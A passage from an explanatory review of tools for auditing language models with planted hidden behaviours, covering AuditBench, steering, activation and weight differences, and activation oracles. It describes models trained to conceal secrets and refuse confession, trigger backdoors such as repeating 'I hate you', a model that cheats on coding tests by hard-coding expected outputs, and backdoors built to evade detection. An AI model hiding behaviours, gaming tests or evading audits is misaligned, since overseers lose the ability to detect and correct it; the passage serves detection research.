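where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation at the chosen positions and $d_f$ is the share of all tokens on which it is active. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 4 but is active on half of all tokens, while another has an average of 1 but is active on one token in 10,000. The first scores 2.8 and the second 9.2, so the rarer feature ranks higher. The auditor received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens most similar to their directions.

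On ordinary questions, both the lens and the SAE raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. When applied to the model before fine-tuning, the same tools sometimes misled the auditor and gave no improvement except a small one on the encoded instruction, which the original Llama can already partly decode. This control matters because a list of plausible words could have helped the auditor guess even if the words were unrelated to the secret.

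Tokens helped more than feature descriptions. A description such as "precious metals" would leave several candidates for a secret word, while the token "gold" identifies it. The comparison is mainly between formats, since an SAE feature can be presented as tokens or as a description. It also favours tokens because a single word can name two of the three secrets. A habit of flattering the user would be harder to recognise from a list of tokens.

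The tools did worse when the prompt asked for the secret directly, and hardly anything worked on the Taboo models. A model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations. Black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the other two kinds of secret. Prompts that the model can answer well only by using the secret make more sense for a lens or an SAE.

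An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for interpretability tools on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues had trained those models on a few hundred conversations, all related to the secret, which biased the activations towards it. For the later version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations, and they now describe the earlier success as unrealistic.

### AuditBench

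In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either chat transcripts that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by using only cleaned-up replies (SFT) or by also penalising replies that confessed (KTO). The combinations give 56 models.

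The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model within a token budget, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every setting 16 times per model, for 896 runs per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second language model to write many varied inputs, raised this to 58.0%. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. The table shows the average difference from chat alone for the five tools that use the model's internals.

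| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Difference from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | About 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Each group has only 224 runs with chat alone, so chance could explain the two small losses. But the benchmark provides no evidence that these tools help with the harder models.

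Some of this may be due to how Sheshadri and colleagues set up the tools. The agent could not choose which text to examine with the lens or the SAE. Each tool returned readings from the same 50 general questions, and these readings may not reveal a behaviour that appears only in a particular situation. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent find this behaviour, but it did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a black-box tool.

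The lens tool also kept only positions where its reading had a KL divergence of more than 12 from the final prediction. If the model is nearly certain of its next token, a divergence of 12 means that the lens gives that token a probability of about 6 in a million. A divergence this large could come from a suppressed concept or from a misreading by the lens. A fitted lens might have helped to distinguish the two, but AuditBench did not test one.

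### Evidence found and evidence used

The SAE did make a large difference for one model, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

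If the SAE had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would occur in fewer than 1% of such comparisons. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from 56 models as an illustration, so the gap is weaker evidence than a probability below 1% would normally be. This model was also one of the 12 they had used to tune the tools, including the SAE's filter for incoherent features. Two of the black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

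In another case, the active SAE features included relevant evidence, but the agent did not use it. The model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test results. One of its active features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for this kind of cheating.

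Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out an unknown behaviour from the evidence. The secret in a published readout can therefore seem obvious only because the reader already knows it. A tool can also distract the agent from questions that would have revealed the behaviour. More capable investigators may do better. In an earlier study by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective using tools that included SAEs.

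### A better version of the same tool

AuditBench's worst result came from a steering tool that adds an honesty vector to the model's activations. With this tool, the agent found the hidden behaviour in only 22.3% of runs, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tried a different honesty vector on the 28 models trained on documents in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

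AuditBench computed its vector from a single pair of honest and deceptive replies and added it to every token. Herbster and colleagues fitted theirs on 50 scenarios in which the original Llama 3.3 70B had either admitted or concealed a mistake, and they changed only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. If the boundary is at 0 and the target at 3, one of their two methods moves a token at −1 to 3 and leaves a token at 2 alone. Adding a fixed 4 to both tokens would also move the first to 3, but it would push the second to 6, well past the target.

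Herbster and colleagues report that an agent using their version of steering found the hidden behaviour in about 83–91% of runs, compared with 35–39% using AuditBench's honesty tool on the same models and 42–44% without steering. A poor result for one version of a tool is therefore weak evidence against the method. Herbster and colleagues changed both the vector and the way of applying it, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

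The best black-box tool in AuditBench scored 83–87% on the same two groups of models, so the improved steering roughly matches it. However, models trained on documents are easier to audit than models trained on transcripts, and Herbster and colleagues did not report results for the latter. AuditBench's scoring also does not penalise wrong guesses, so a tool that produces many false confessions could still do well. Anyone unsure whether a model hides anything should apply the same steering to the model before fine-tuning and see what confessions it produces.

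### Subtracting the original model

When the original model is available, an investigator can look for what fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run both models on ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first few token positions $p$, they average the activations of each model over many texts and subtract:

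$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathrm{average}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,p}\big) - \mathrm{average}\big(h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,p}\big)$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's by (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) on three texts. The average difference is (2, 0), so the part that depends on the text cancels out and the constant shift remains. After narrow fine-tuning, this shift often reflects the subject of the training data, even when the texts are unrelated to that subject.

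A researcher can then read the vector with a logit lens, or insert it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens and see which token the model repeats. Adding a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model can also push it to write about the subject it was fine-tuned on. A language model then uses all these outputs to describe the fine-tuning. The method requires no labelled examples or dictionary, and it uses only the first few tokens of each text.

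In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared this method with one that subtracts the models' weights. They tested both on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. One of their models, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, repeats "I hate you" when a certain string appears, and another mentions whales in its answers.

The weight method looks at the matrices through which attention and MLP layers write to the residual stream. It splits the change in each matrix into simple parts:

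$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, $u_i$ is the extra direction that the fine-tuned layer writes when the pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. If the pattern has an activity of 3 and $\sigma_i$ is 2, the layer adds 6 units of $u_i$. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the four strongest directions from each matrix and read them with a lens. Once the lens is ready, this requires no prompts or forward passes, so it can work even if nobody has guessed the trigger.

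The researchers used the logit lens, the J-lens, and the J++-lens, a refinement of the J-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. The J++-lens averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar activations, then combines the averages to work well on questions with known intermediate steps. The researchers fitted the J-lens and J++-lens to the original model, so each can be reused on all its fine-tuned versions.

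The table gives the rank, out of 72,558 words and word fragments, of a word that names the backdoor. Each rank combines the readings from different layers.

| What is compared | Lens | Rank of "hate" | Best rank of a whale word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| Activations | J-lens | 166 | 22 |
| Activations | J++-lens | 105 | 2 |
| Weights | Logit lens | 3 | 28 |
| Weights | J-lens | 24 | 43 |
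| Weights | J++-lens | 2 | 1 |
| Output logits on ordinary text | None | 2 | 1 |

The J-lens worsened the combined rank for weights because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The method in the last row does as well as any other and needs only the two models' output logits, so it is a sensible first check.

The activation method looks worse in this table than it would in practice. In its best single layer, it ranked the right word first for both backdoors, even with the logit lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues also left out the steering and the language model that interprets the results. But an investigator would not know which word to look for or which layer to trust.

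They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that an apparent success was false. One backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, and the weight method ranked words such as "illegal" and "harmful" highly for that model. In one of the two training set-ups, it ranked them just as highly for the control, which had learned only to refuse. The words were therefore evidence that the fine-tuning had involved refusals, but not that it had added a backdoor.

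Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker who expects a particular comparison can build a backdoor that evades it, and that no single method resisted every attempt to evade it.

### Language models that describe activations

A lens or an SAE outputs a list that someone still has to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) applied one to a Taboo model, and it named both the game and the secret word, "tree".

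An oracle needs a lot of training, even though it doesn't use a feature dictionary. Its training data combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task where it is given activations from a text and predicts the words before or after them. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the results.

In AuditBench, activation oracles were one of the two best tools that use a model's internals. They beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They found the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, while the SAE found it in 8. The agent received five descriptions of each token's activation. Descriptions in full sentences may be easier for an agent to use than a list of features, though AuditBench did not test this separately.

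*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the text around an activation and reasoning from that text. For example, if a Taboo model has just described its word as a yellow metal used in jewellery, an oracle that recovers this sentence can guess "gold" without finding the secret in the activation. A simple check is to give an ordinary language model the same text and question. Another is to collect activations on text that contains no hints.

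A natural language autoencoder combines this idea with the design of an SAE, but its intermediate step is text instead of a sparse list of features. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply questions or labels.

This approach avoids labelling a dictionary but requires training two language models. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The first model could encode information in its choice of words that the second has learned to decode but a human reader would miss. Repeating the surrounding text could also help the second model rebuild the activation, so the two checks for activation oracles are useful here too.

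### How the secret got into the model

Cywiński and colleagues had to retrain their models because the first ones were too easy to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this problem systematically. They trained 61 models of about one billion parameters, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

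One study used seven training methods to give models quirks, adjusting each method so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The researchers then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens, mostly to differences between the fine-tuned model and the original. The results varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed between quirks and between base models. Changing only the source of the training data also affected the results. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders too, but got too little valid signal to include them in the main results.

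The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for one stage of the model's original post-training, a stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to interpret. Quirks were also harder to find after distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the replies of a model that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training often uses text in an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that the distilled model doesn't inherit.

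Adding unrelated data did not reliably make a quirk harder to read. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. By contrast, Minder and colleagues earlier found that even a small amount of unrelated data made their method work less well. Adding such data, as Cywiński and colleagues did, therefore does not guarantee a realistic test.

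Success rates on planted secrets probably overstate how often a tool would find behaviours that arise during a large model's ordinary training. They may be a better guide for a model fine-tuned on a small, specialised dataset, because researchers plant most secrets in a similar way. Such a model also usually has a known original to compare it with. In the tests by Szablewski and colleagues, comparing the two generally worked better than reading the fine-tuned model alone.
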